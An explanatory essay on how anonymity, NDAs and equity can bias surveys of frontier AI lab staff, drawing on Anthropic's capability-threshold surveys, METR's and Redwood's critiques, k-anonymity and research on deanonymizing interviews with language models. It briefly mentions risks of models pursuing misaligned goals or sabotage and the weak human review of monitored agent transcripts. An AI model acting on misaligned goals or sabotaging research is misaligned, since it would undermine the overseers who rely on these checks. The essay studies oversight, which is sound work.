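# Anonymity, nondisclosure agreements and equity as sources of bias in surveys of AI lab staff

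## What surveys of AI lab staff are for, and how their answers go wrong

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of them survey their own employees, and a few outside groups try to do the same. The questions cover whether safety work is sound and how capable the models have become, and labs can use the answers as evidence about risk. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a public report that its models posed very little risk of automating research and development. That argument rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members, according to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

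People who answer such a survey have a personal stake in what they say. Colleagues may recognise a member of a small safety team from two or three details. Many employees have signed agreements that limit what they may say about the company, and many own equity in it. A survey's credibility depends on how much these pressures distort the answers, and survey researchers have fairly exact terms for the ways that can happen.

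### What staff can see

A lab's safety framework is its written rules for keeping catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe an information asymmetry between the people who carry out those rules and practically everyone else, including governments, customers and even the lab's own senior management and board.

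The checking of AI agents, which now do much of the research work inside labs, is a good example. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report from Anthropic's published figures that automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and that people read about 50 of them. Those reviewers and their colleagues know best whether they are careful, rushed or out of their depth. Anthropic says it has not tested this human review extensively. Labs disclose such information voluntarily and irregularly, each using its own measures, and the reports they release with new models describe the model rather than the organisation.

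Bringing in outsiders helps, but only to a limited extent. From August to October 2026, METR worked at Anthropic with access to internal data and staff interviews. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish welcomed the resulting report because most research happens inside the labs and outsiders struggle to tell how fast it is going. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Pistillo and colleagues report that a planned check on how much computing power goes to safety work was also dropped partway through.

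A survey is cheap by comparison. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose regular staff surveys as one of 14 ways to track how much AI research is now done by AI, and they rate the idea as highly feasible. The main challenge they foresee is keeping response rates up without wearing people out, which looks optimistic for reasons explained below. Homewood and colleagues point out that employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they never took to upper management, so a survey could also reveal something new.

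### Culture questions and capability questions

Some questions are about a workplace's safety culture, such as whether employees can raise a concern and what happens to it if they do. The nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has opened a survey of this kind to employees of six labs. It covers awareness of concerns that someone could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and the channels for disclosing them.

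Capability questions are about the models. Chan and colleagues' sample questions include how much faster a researcher works with AI tools on a given task, and how far those tools could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Anthropic has asked its own staff a version of the second question about its model Claude Opus 4.5.

Survey questions about a respondent's own attitudes and questions that call for an estimate go wrong in different ways. An engineer knows better than anyone whether she would be afraid to report a problem, but she may not admit it. If a survey asks her whether a model could do a junior colleague's job, she has to estimate, and she may be wrong even if she answers candidly.

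Either a high or a low answer to a capability question can also suit the company. A researcher who reports an enormous speed-up makes the product look good. In Anthropic's risk report, a low answer was the reassuring one, because the case for low risk depended on the model being unable to replace entry-level researchers easily. So a reader can't tell which way staff members' interest in the company might bias the number without knowing what the company planned to use it for.

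### Anonymous and confidential surveys

A survey is anonymous if nobody, including the organiser, can link an answer to a person. It is confidential if the organiser can make the link but promises not to reveal it. Respondents to a confidential survey therefore rely on the organiser's good faith and data security.

A survey can leave out names and still not be anonymous. The definition in University of Maine's *Anonymous vs. Confidential* also rules out details that would probably identify someone in combination, such as an occupation and the years spent in it when the sample is small. Claremont McKenna College's *Anonymous vs. Confidential* gives the hypothetical example of an online survey of the college's professors in which one respondent is an Asian-American woman, aged 50 to 55, in a particular department. She thinks she is anonymous, but anyone with the data and a staff directory could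 work out who she is. Her answers are only confidential, and only for as long as the people holding the data don't reveal her identity.

Software for employee surveys uses a looser standard of anonymity. Microsoft warns in its documentation that people sometimes use "anonymous" and "confidential" interchangeably. It then describes an anonymous survey as one with no way to "definitively" link data to an individual, but allows such a survey to include demographic questions. The answers might still identify an employee who is the only person in her office with her job title.

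### Three routes to a false result

Suppose a lab announces that 20% of its staff are worried about the safety of a new model. That figure can mislead in three ways. The people who answered may not be representative of the staff. They may have misreported, meaning that they gave an answer that differs from what they believe. Or everyone may have answered honestly, but many of them were mistaken about the model.

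**The wrong people answer.** The main form of this is nonresponse bias, the error that arises because those who answer differ from those who do not. Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, derive its size in a few lines. Write r for the share of staff who respond. The true average is then a mixture of two groups:

true mean = r × (mean of responders) + (1 − r) × (mean of nonresponders)

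The organiser only ever sees the mean of responders. Subtracting the true mean from it leaves the bias:

bias = (1 − r) × (mean of responders − mean of nonresponders)

Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees and a survey response rate of 31%, the rate in one real lab survey. If 20% of the 310 respondents and 40% of the 690 nonrespondents are worried, then 62 + 276 = 338 employees are worried, or 33.8%. The lab publishes 20%, which is 13.8 percentage points too low. The formula gives the same gap: 0.69 × (0.20 − 0.40) = −0.138.

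The 40% is made up, and in a real survey nobody would know it. The true share of worried employees would be 6.2% if none of those who didn't answer were worried, and 75.2% if all of them were. Without information about the people who didn't answer, the published 20% is compatible with anything in between.

A low response rate does not by itself discredit a survey. In an example from Groves and Couper about household spending on clothes, 95% of people respond and spend $201 on average, while the few who don't respond spend $501, so the survey's average is off by $15. If only 60% respond, still averaging $201, but nonresponders spend a similar $228, the error is smaller, at $10.80. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and bias. It also describes a comparison between a Pew Research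 Center survey with a 25% response rate and a more thorough one that reached 50%, in which the results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 items.

Nonresponse biases a survey when people's reasons for not answering are related to what the survey measures. For example, people who volunteer are also more likely to answer surveys, so surveys overstate how much volunteering goes on. The difference persists within demographic groups, so the usual correction of giving more weight to under-represented groups cannot remove the bias. A safety-culture survey seems to have a similar problem, because an employee who doubts that it's safe to raise a concern has much the same reason to doubt that it's safe to respond. The bias could also run the other way if people with a grievance are the most eager to answer, and the response rate doesn't show which is happening.

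Differences in response rates can also distort comparisons between teams. Suppose nonresponders are 20 points more worried than responders in every team, and 90% of one team answers but only 31% of another. The first team's figure would be 2 points too low and the second's 13.8 points too low. If the two teams were equally worried, the one with the lower response rate would appear nearly 12 points less worried.

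**People misreport.** An employee may complete the survey but slant the answers, most obviously out of fear of a manager. Chan and colleagues note that researchers might also have reputational incentives to understate how much AI contributed to high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run. Even a full response rate doesn't correct this, because the formula for nonresponse bias assumes that every recorded answer is accurate.

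**People sincerely believe something false.** This is especially likely when the questions are about AI capabilities. Chan and colleagues warn that people may overrate a tool when it is new, then underrate it once they are used to it and expect more from a meaningful boost. If a tool takes over a task completely, researchers may stop thinking of that task as part of their job and leave it out of their answers. People's beliefs can also be biased towards what is profitable for them to believe, which is called motivated belief.

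Honest estimates can be far off. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in interviews and informal polls on the messaging service Slack, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae.

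These two numbers measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure error. A researcher can write code far faster and still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. METR nonetheless treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because individual gains don't add up to company-wide acceleration and partly because people had answered with little effort. METR (2026) had similarly criticized the 16-person survey in the February risk report for its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, citing its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. These objections did not include dishonesty by respondents.

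If employees believe a promise of anonymity, it can reduce misreporting caused by fear of being recognised, and it can persuade some people to respond who would otherwise have stayed away because of that fear. It does not bring in people who are too busy to answer, and it does not correct sincere errors.

Anonymity can make the first problem worse, because an organiser who does not know who is answering cannot easily check that they work at a lab. AIWI tries to screen out impostors with trivia questions that only an insider should be able to answer.

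### The pressures behind the answers

Homewood and colleagues write about outside reviewers who check whether a lab is following its safety framework and who may interview staff as part of the review. They count self-censorship among the main limitations of such reviews, since employees may withhold or alter information. Their explanation of self-censorship also applies to surveys, with little change.

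The first reason the paper gives for people staying silent is fear of retaliation, from colleagues as well as managers. In a survey, that fear depends on whether somebody can work out who gave an answer, so the size of a team and the details requested on the form matter a great deal. The second reason is futility. People who expect nothing to change have little reason to speak, however safe it may be.

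Money is another source of bias. Employees want to keep their high pay, and a workplace can develop what the authors call a "code of silence" about compliance problems. They cite an experiment by Balafoutas and colleagues (2020) in which groups could act dishonestly when their members shared a reward, and they suggest that a model release or a rise in the company's market value could be such a reward. Staff who hold equity (shares, options or similar claims on the company's value) have a direct stake in that reward.

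The remaining worry is legal. Employees who have signed nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid sharing specified information, may fear that talking to an outside reviewer would breach them. The authors add that a review showing that a company knew of a potential harm and failed to respond could help to establish negligence in a later lawsuit. A loyal employee might hesitate to describe such a failure in writing even without an NDA.

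This is a persuasive account of how staff might come to censor themselves, but the authors don't measure any of it at a frontier lab, so we can't tell from it how large the effect is. It does suggest that anonymity will help with some sources of bias more than others. Hiding who answered directly addresses the fear of retaliation. It makes a breach of an NDA harder to trace, but doesn't make the disclosure permissible. It does very little about the bias from equity, because bad survey results could lower the value of everyone's shares no matter who gave which answer.

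That last motive is unlikely to make many people lie deliberately in a large survey, because one person's answer has little effect on the result. With 310 responses, one answer to a yes-or-no question moves the result by about a third of a percentage point, compared with more than six points when there are only 16.

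## Surveys that AI labs have run on their own staff

Anthropic has surveyed its own staff several times, including the 16-person survey behind its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026), which reports a spring 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, also lists earlier attempts to measure how much AI helps engineers and researchers like those at the major labs, and every survey on that list that took place inside a lab was Anthropic's. Outsiders can criticise these surveys in some detail because Anthropic has published raw counts for two of them and the full questionnaire for a third.

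### The 2025 work survey

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they used its AI model, Claude. It interviewed 53 of them and also studied logs from Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic (2025) published the results that December in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. Their estimates for a year earlier were 28% and 20%.

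Anthropic recruited about half of these people by posting the survey in several Slack channels, which brought in 68 responses. For the rest, it chose 20 teams from its organisational chart and directly messaged five to ten people on each. Of the 207 people it messaged, 64 (31%) responded. Anthropic does not give a response rate for the Slack posts, and calculating one would require knowing how many people read them.

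Anthropic's researchers suspect that people who were especially engaged with Claude, or who had strong opinions about it, were more likely to respond. This could push the averages either way, though people who hardly use Claude seem the least likely to fill in a 24-question form about it. A rough test would be to check whether the Slack volunteers reported bigger gains than the people Anthropic messaged.

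The first item on Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is the respondent's name. The next five are years of experience, number of direct reports, team, the balance between research and engineering in the job, and start date at Anthropic. The survey was therefore confidential at best. Deleting the names afterwards would not have made it anonymous, because a team and a start date will often identify one person. Anthropic needed a way to reach people for interviews, but a separate sign-up form would have provided one without attaching a name to every answer.

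Anthropic's report on the survey says that respondents may have inflated their assessments of Claude's impact because their answers weren't anonymous and they all worked for Anthropic. This would be an example of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. The report says that future research would benefit from anonymous data collection.

It's hard to say how much the lack of anonymity affected the answers. Staff did say some unflattering things about the technology. More than half thought they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to Claude, and some interviewees worried about losing the skills they needed to check its code. One expected AI to "make me and many others irrelevant" in the long term. But criticising a manager or a safety decision under your own name takes more nerve, and the questionnaire has no items about either.

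The answer options could also bias responses, whether or not respondents are named. The question about current productivity offers eight answers: one for getting less done, one for no significant change and six for getting more done. A respondent could reasonably infer that a gain is the normal answer.

People also tend to misjudge this kind of effect. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that developers overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points. The 50% rise in output per hour that Anthropic's staff reported is equivalent to a third less time per task, so an error of that size could account for all of it. Anthropic responds that the conditions that slowed METR's developers, such as large and complex codebases, closely match the kinds of work its staff choose not to give to Claude.

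Anthropic also reports that merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer per day rose 67% after its engineers adopted Claude Code, and says this roughly corroborates the survey. The rise supports the survey's results but doesn't confirm them, because some of the extra changes were probably worth less than the average earlier change. Respondents estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done without it, including small fixes and optional tools.

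### Opus 4.6 and the entry-level researcher

No safety decision depended on the work survey, but Anthropic has also surveyed staff to help decide whether a new model has crossed a danger threshold in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In early 2026, one such threshold was the ability to do the entire job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

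Anthropic had previously relied on automated tests to rule this out, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of them that they no longer provided useful evidence. The company based its decision mainly on a staff survey, according to the *System Card* (2026) released with the model.

Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with better tooling and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out longer tasks). Eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

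Several of the five who disagreed had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five directly and reports that each either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then wrote in its summary that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could meet the threshold, whereas 5 of 16 (31%) had given a worrying answer before the follow-up.

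In Anthropic's defence, the same document contains the original counts and describes the case for ruling out the threshold as "more tenuous than for any previous model". Anthropic also chose to write an additional report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it would have to for a model over the threshold. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Claude. This time Anthropic included people in infrastructure and maintenance roles because it thought the heaviest users' jobs might be unusually easy to automate, though it acknowledged that people need substantial experience with a model to judge it well.

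Anthropic may not have needed zero positive answers. It had not decided in advance how many would count against the model, and says only that it would broadly expect a model over the threshold to get "many affirmative responses" across most or all of the company's technical domains. Five positive answers out of 16 might well have fallen short of that. If Anthropic had set a number beforehand, it could have published the first answers as they stood and explained why they did not change its decision.

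### METR's objections

METR saw the survey's questions under a nondisclosure agreement and examined the survey as part of its review of the February risk report. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) classifies each fault by its effect on the report's conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion, while a significant one adds meaningful uncertainty to a claim without overturning the conclusion.

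A significant issue is that the lowest option for the replacement question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who saw a 1% chance and someone who saw a 49% chance had to choose the same answer. Anthropic would have obtained the same unanimous result if every respondent had privately put the chance at 40%, which is not a very low chance of crossing a danger threshold. METR suggests adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

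METR also doubts that staff can answer such questions accurately, given what it found in its own trials. It especially doubts that people who haven't spent much time with a model can judge how much better it could perform with improved tooling.

A zero from 16 people establishes little, though METR considers the sample size a minor issue. If 17% of Anthropic's technical staff thought the model could replace a junior researcher, a random sample of 16 would still miss all of them about one time in 20 (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05), and Anthropic's sample wasn't random.

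METR also criticizes the survey's framing. Anthropic called the form the "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after AI Safety Level 4, a stricter tier of safeguards. The introduction told respondents that their answers were one of the main inputs on whether to rule that level in or out. METR thinks the title and introduction could have made people somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the level out, though it does not think mentioning the survey's purpose was inappropriate. The crucial question was in a table whose label referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which METR thinks could have led respondents to understate what the model could do.

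Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR points out that an employee may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that the follow-up messages put strong pressure on anyone in this case, but it saw only summaries of them.

Selective follow-up can bias a result even if it makes no one uncomfortable. Some of the five had evidently misunderstood the question. Some of the other eleven may have misunderstood it too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than the real one, but Anthropic never checked. The follow-up could therefore correct only errors that made the model look dangerous. Anthropic could have avoided this by contacting all 16, or the five plus a few of the eleven chosen at random.

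The follow-up also didn't quite support Anthropic's claim that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five never directly answered that the model was below it. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR still considered the claim inaccurate. By METR's account, fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one didn't answer the question. METR rated this a significant issue in the original version of its review, then removed it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the risk report.

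METR nonetheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the risk report. METR had tested the model itself, and the public had been using it for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of research. METR says it would probably have disagreed if the risk report had been its only evidence.

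Most of these faults could occur just as easily in an anonymous survey.

| Feature of the Opus 4.6 survey | METR's rating | Possible in an anonymous survey? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest available answer was "<50%" | Significant | Yes |
| Staff may misjudge AI's effect on their work | Significant | Yes |
| Title and labels hinted at an expected answer | Minor | Yes |
| Only 16 responses | Minor | Yes |
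| Follow-up only with those who gave higher-risk answers | Minor | No |

METR recommended finer answer options, a larger sample, neutral wording and a better description of how much access respondents had to the model, but it did not recommend anonymity.

METR's ratings may understate the importance of identifiability. They describe how much each fault matters to the conclusion about Opus 4.6, which METR accepted on other grounds, not how much each fault changed the survey result. The follow-up is the only item in the table that we know changed anyone's recorded view, and Anthropic could send those messages only because it knew who had given which answer. The leading label is probably also a bigger problem when answers have names attached, since people can see from it which answer their employer expects.

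However, anonymity would have made it harder to find out whether a respondent had misread the threshold, and Anthropic was right to want to know if one had. With an anonymous form, it would have had to anticipate the confusion, for example by asking people to describe what they thought an entry-level researcher does, and by deciding beforehand how to treat contradictory answers.

### Mythos Preview and the fourfold speed-up

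Anthropic next surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that it made available to a limited group of partners in April 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), one person thought it was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6, but this time it chose not to.

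The new system card gives no reason for the change. On 25 March, 13 days before the card came out, METR sent Anthropic a draft list of its disagreements with the February risk report, so the criticism may have contributed to the change. Publishing the first answers was an improvement. The remark about what a discussion would have done is less helpful, because Anthropic had only tried such discussions with people who gave worrying answers.

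Anthropic calls Mythos Preview "a striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, yet the share of surveyed staff who gave a worrying answer was slightly lower for Mythos Preview (five of 18) than for Opus 4.6 (five of 16). Staff may have learned from the previous survey what the threshold meant, or noticed that answering "likely" led to a message from a colleague. The result may also be noise, which is quite possible in samples this small.

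The survey also mattered less by this point. Anthropic had rewritten its policy, and the new threshold required a model either to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or to speed up AI progress dramatically, for instance by doubling its pace. The company says its main reason for thinking Mythos Preview fell short was its daily experience of using the model. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, made this judgement, drawing on interactions with employees and observations of their work. Anthropic admits that it is difficult to make the basis for this judgement clear to outsiders.

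A second set of staff answers got far more attention. Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than they would be with no AI at all. The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean was around 4×. (To find the geometric mean of three answers, multiply them together and take the cube root. For answers of 1×, 2× and 32× it is 4×, while the ordinary average is nearly 12×, so it limits the influence of a few enormous claims.)

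Where Anthropic reports the 4× figure, it does not say how many people responded, how it collected their answers, or whether colleagues could see one another's answers. METR describes the survey as a "130-person slack poll". That is a much larger group than 18, but votes on Slack may be less private than answers on a form. People often vote by adding an emoji to a message, which shows everyone in the channel who chose what, although some polling tools hide the names. If votes were visible, people may have felt pressure from their peers as well as their employer. Later voters may also have adjusted their answers to fit the running tally, which would make the 130 votes less informative than 130 independent estimates.

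A more basic problem is that the 4× figure is ambiguous. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objects that Anthropic had not published the wording of the question, defined productivity or indicated how long people spent on their answers. One respondent might have meant that this week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, and another that AI was as useful as having everyone at the company do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. The second claim is much stronger, and Redwood's low-confidence guess for the speedup in that sense was about 1.55×.

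The choice of definition matters because of the threshold. Anthropic argued that its staff would need to report an uplift roughly ten times larger than 4× before overall progress doubled. Redwood reached a very different figure using a simple model in which progress in algorithms is proportional to

(speed of labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If people work four times faster with the same computing power, algorithms improve 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Redwood attributes roughly two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to bigger training runs, so total progress would be about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). On these assumptions, total progress would double at a labour speed-up of about 5.3×, not 40×. The exponents are guesses, and Redwood says that other plausible values would change the results a lot. But if 4× had the stronger meaning, Anthropic was close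 to its own threshold, and if it had the weaker meaning, we can conclude little from it.

METR's survey of technical workers suggests that wording can strongly affect the answers. The median respondent reported a 3× increase in speed from AI, but only a 1.4× to 2× increase in the value of their work, depending on how METR phrased the question. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* found a wider gap within Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February podcast that coding models provided a total speed-up of perhaps 15–20%, while staff in the Opus 4.6 survey published that month put their productivity gain at 152% on average. Both could be right if Amodei was thinking about the whole company's pace and staff about their own tasks.

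Anthropic responded to the demand for detail by releasing more information about the survey, and how it interpreted the results, in the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7. The post's author noted this in an edit and thanked the company.

Redwood would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about different definitions of productivity than from an unbiased sample, and METR recommends asking managers or specialists in measuring productivity. These people may well give more accurate answers, but there are fewer of them, so each would be easier to identify.

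### Opus 5

By July 2026, at least one of Anthropic's assessments no longer included the staff survey. The section on automated AI research in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no survey about replacing entry-level researchers. As with Mythos Preview, Anthropic mainly argues that it used the model extensively in its daily work and did not find it close to substituting for its researchers, especially senior ones.

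Anthropic supports this with a capability index based on many benchmarks and with internal measures of how much AI is accelerating its work. The internal measures combine "direct productivity estimates" with data on usage and output. Anthropic says they show a meaningful acceleration, concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement, but not a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

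Anthropic does not explain in the card where the productivity estimates come from, and they may well include staff's own reports. Staff were still giving such reports later in the year, in the interviews and Slack polls behind the twelvefold figure. Anthropic says it limits what it publishes of its internal measures for competitive reasons. METR could find fault with the Opus 4.6 survey because Anthropic had shared the questions and the original counts. Outsiders have much less to work with if they want to check the judgement on Opus 5, and the employees whose experience informed it had no more anonymity than the 16 who filled in the form.

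## How members of a small safety team can be identified from their answers

Someone with a staff list could have matched many of the answers in Anthropic's 2025 work survey to the people who gave them, even without the names. Matching is even easier on a small safety team, because there are few candidates and members know a lot about one another's work.

### Counting who is alone

K-anonymity is the usual measure of how well people are hidden when a form asks for identifying details such as role, tenure and office. In *K-Anonymity*, Sweeney (2002) defines a set of records as having this property if nobody can distinguish any person's information from that of at least k − 1 others in the set. In a survey, this means that each respondent must have the same identifying details as at least k − 1 other respondents. If k is 5, a manager who knows an employee's role, tenure and office can at best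 narrow the employee's answers down to five forms. If k is 1, the manager may be able to identify the employee's form.

Suppose a survey of a 12-person team asks for role (researcher or engineer), tenure (under a year, one to three years, or longer) and office (San Francisco or London). These seem like harmless questions, but they allow 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. If people fall into the combinations at random, each of an employee's 11 colleagues has an 11/12 chance of landing in a different one from hers. The chance that all 11 do is

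(11/12)^11 ≈ 0.38

So on average, about 4.6 of the 12 people have a combination of answers that no colleague shares. Another 4.6 share theirs with exactly one colleague, which gives them little protection within the team, because each of the two can recognize their own form and infer that the other is their colleague's. The remaining people, fewer than three on average, each share theirs with at least two colleagues.

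The number of people who are alone depends heavily on how much the form asks:

| Details requested from a team of 12 | Combinations | Chance of being alone | Average number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role and office | 4 | 4% | 0.5 |
| Role and tenure | 6 | 13% | 1.6 |
| Role, tenure and office | 12 | 38% | 4.6 |
| The same three and one more yes-or-no question | 24 | 63% | 7.5 |

Real teams aren't spread evenly across the possible combinations of answers. An even spread is the worst case for 12 people and 12 combinations, because everyone's combination is unique. If most of the team are researchers in San Francisco, fewer people will have a unique combination, but those who do will be the unusual members, such as the only engineer in London, and their colleagues will think of them immediately.

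These figures apply to anyone who can see individual forms, or results broken down by all three details. If a lab publishes only a total for the whole team, outsiders have no forms to match to team members, but anyone who holds the raw file still does.

Some real teams are smaller than 12. In *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (December 2025), The Verge profiled Anthropic's societal impacts team, which had nine people out of a staff of more than 2,000. With the same three questions, each of them would have about an even chance of being the only team member with their combination of answers. The Verge also reported that the team had no direct counterpart at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other big competitors. A survey of several labs could therefore reveal that these nine worked at Anthropic if it asked about their area of work, even if it didn't ask about their employer.

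The figure of nine dates from 2025. eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* reports that in March 2026 Anthropic combined the team with two others in a new research arm, the Anthropic Institute. Anthropic says it is expanding all three teams. A survey that reported results only for the whole institute would make the original members harder to identify, as long as the form didn't ask respondents which of the three teams they belonged to.

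### When everyone gives the same answer

A respondent can lose her privacy even if nobody can tell which form is hers. Suppose a lab asks a nine-person team whether they could safely report a concern to management, collects no identifying details, and publishes only the team's total. If all nine answer no, every manager who reads the total knows what each of them said.

An average can also reveal individual answers. If a team's mean score on a scale from 1 to 5 is exactly 1, everyone on the team chose 1.

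Near-unanimous results are almost as revealing. If eight of the nine say they don't feel safe, a manager who guesses that a particular member gave that answer has an eight in nine chance of being right. The one member who answered differently knows for certain what all the others said.

Computer scientists address this with a further condition called l-diversity, which requires every group of people with the same identifying details to include at least l different answers to the sensitive question. For a yes-or-no question, l can be at most 2, and in the simplest version of the rule, a group split eight to one meets that requirement. Stricter versions also require that the less common answers aren't too rare.

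If everyone responds, an organiser can work out k from a staff list before sending the survey, but she can't work out l until she has their answers. So she can't honestly promise a small team beforehand that its total will conceal everyone's answer, unless she is prepared to withhold the total.

Unanimity is much more likely in small teams. If each person independently has a 90% chance of giving a particular answer, all nine members of a team will give it 39% of the time (0.9^9), while all members of a group of 100 will do so about 0.003% of the time. Colleagues who work closely together and have seen the same incidents probably agree more often than independent people would.

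Anthropic's reported result for Claude Opus 4.6, "0 of 16", was unanimous, so anyone who learned that a colleague had taken part also learned that colleague's official answer. That answer was comfortable to have on record, but a unanimous "yes" would have revealed each participant's answer just as clearly.

### What comments give away

Surveys often end with a comment box, where staff can explain what is wrong but are also most likely to identify themselves. For example, someone might write, "The evaluation I ran in March found a problem, and the final report left it out." The comment contains no name, role or office, but everyone on the team knows who ran the evaluation in March.

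Even a question with fixed answers can identify a respondent if management already knows the true answer for some people. If a form asks whether the respondent has formally raised a safety concern in the past year, and only one person on the team has, a "yes" identifies her and reveals that every other answer on the form is hers too.

Outsiders don't know who ran which evaluation, but AI models have made this sort of thing much easier to find out. Most of the recent evidence comes from a set of interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025, with some details redacted, in which 1,250 professionals described how they use AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used language models with web search to look for published work that matched what the scientists had said about their projects. Of 24 interviews that mentioned such work, she linked six to specific publications.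 Some of these were dissertations, which have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

Other researchers then found more matches. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, judged that their system had correctly identified nine of 33 scientists and named the wrong person twice. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that were consistent across repeated runs. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the true names, so all these counts depend on the researchers' judgement that the details fit.

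Wen and Li avoided that problem by generating 822 artificial interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. Their five best model configurations named the right person in 47–48% of cases. The rate would be lower for the general public, because everyone in the sample had posted about themselves online and linked to their own pages. Safety researchers who publish under their own names may be similar to the people in the sample. Professors were the easiest group to identify. On average, the configurations confidently and correctly named about half of them, compared with 6% of actors.

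Deleting names from comments gives limited protection. Wen and Li took 143 interviews in which at least one of 12 configurations had identified the right person, and used standard software to mask names and similar details. At least one configuration still succeeded on 85% of the interviews. The average success rate fell from 75% to 62%, and to 46% when they also paraphrased the text. The remaining clues were in ordinary descriptions, such as a role combined with a project and a time period. An organiser who removed all such descriptions from a safety survey would often remove the complaint too.

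A two-line comment in a staff survey reveals much less than these interviews, in which Anthropic's interviewer asked the scientists to describe a recent project from start to finish and drew out more detail with follow-up questions. But a colleague trying to identify who wrote the comment has to choose between nine people rather than search the whole internet. Lermen and colleagues note that identification gets harder as the pool of candidates grows, and a manager starts with a very small pool and a good memory of who worked on what.

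A wrong guess can also do harm. In Wen and Li's tests, a model sometimes had the right person in its search results but didn't choose them, and in 82% of those cases it named a specific wrong person. Managers trying to work out who wrote a critical comment could make the same mistake. The employee they wrongly suspected would have trouble clearing herself without revealing her own answers.

Li's exchange with Anthropic shows that the two sides of a promise can understand it very differently. In one part of the study, the interviewer told participants that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". When Li reported her findings, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying information if they wanted anonymity. It described its redactions as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".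 A participant could easily have taken the assurance to mean that nobody could identify her.

### Whether people answer differently when someone could recognise them

Survey researchers expect people to answer at least some questions differently when they could be identified, which makes the results less accurate. Höglinger, Jann and Diekmann (2016), drawing on a 2007 review by Tourangeau and Yan, distinguish questions that feel too personal from questions where a third party might punish the respondent for the answer. People tend to skip the personal questions, but when they fear punishment they are more likely to answer falsely. Most safety-culture questions carry that risk of punishment, so an organiser can't measure the problem by counting blank answers.

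In *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, Ong and Weiss (2000) gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates, promising anonymity to some and confidentiality to others. They had independent information about whether 79 of the students had cheated. Among those who had, 74% of the students promised anonymity admitted it, compared with 25% of those promised confidentiality.

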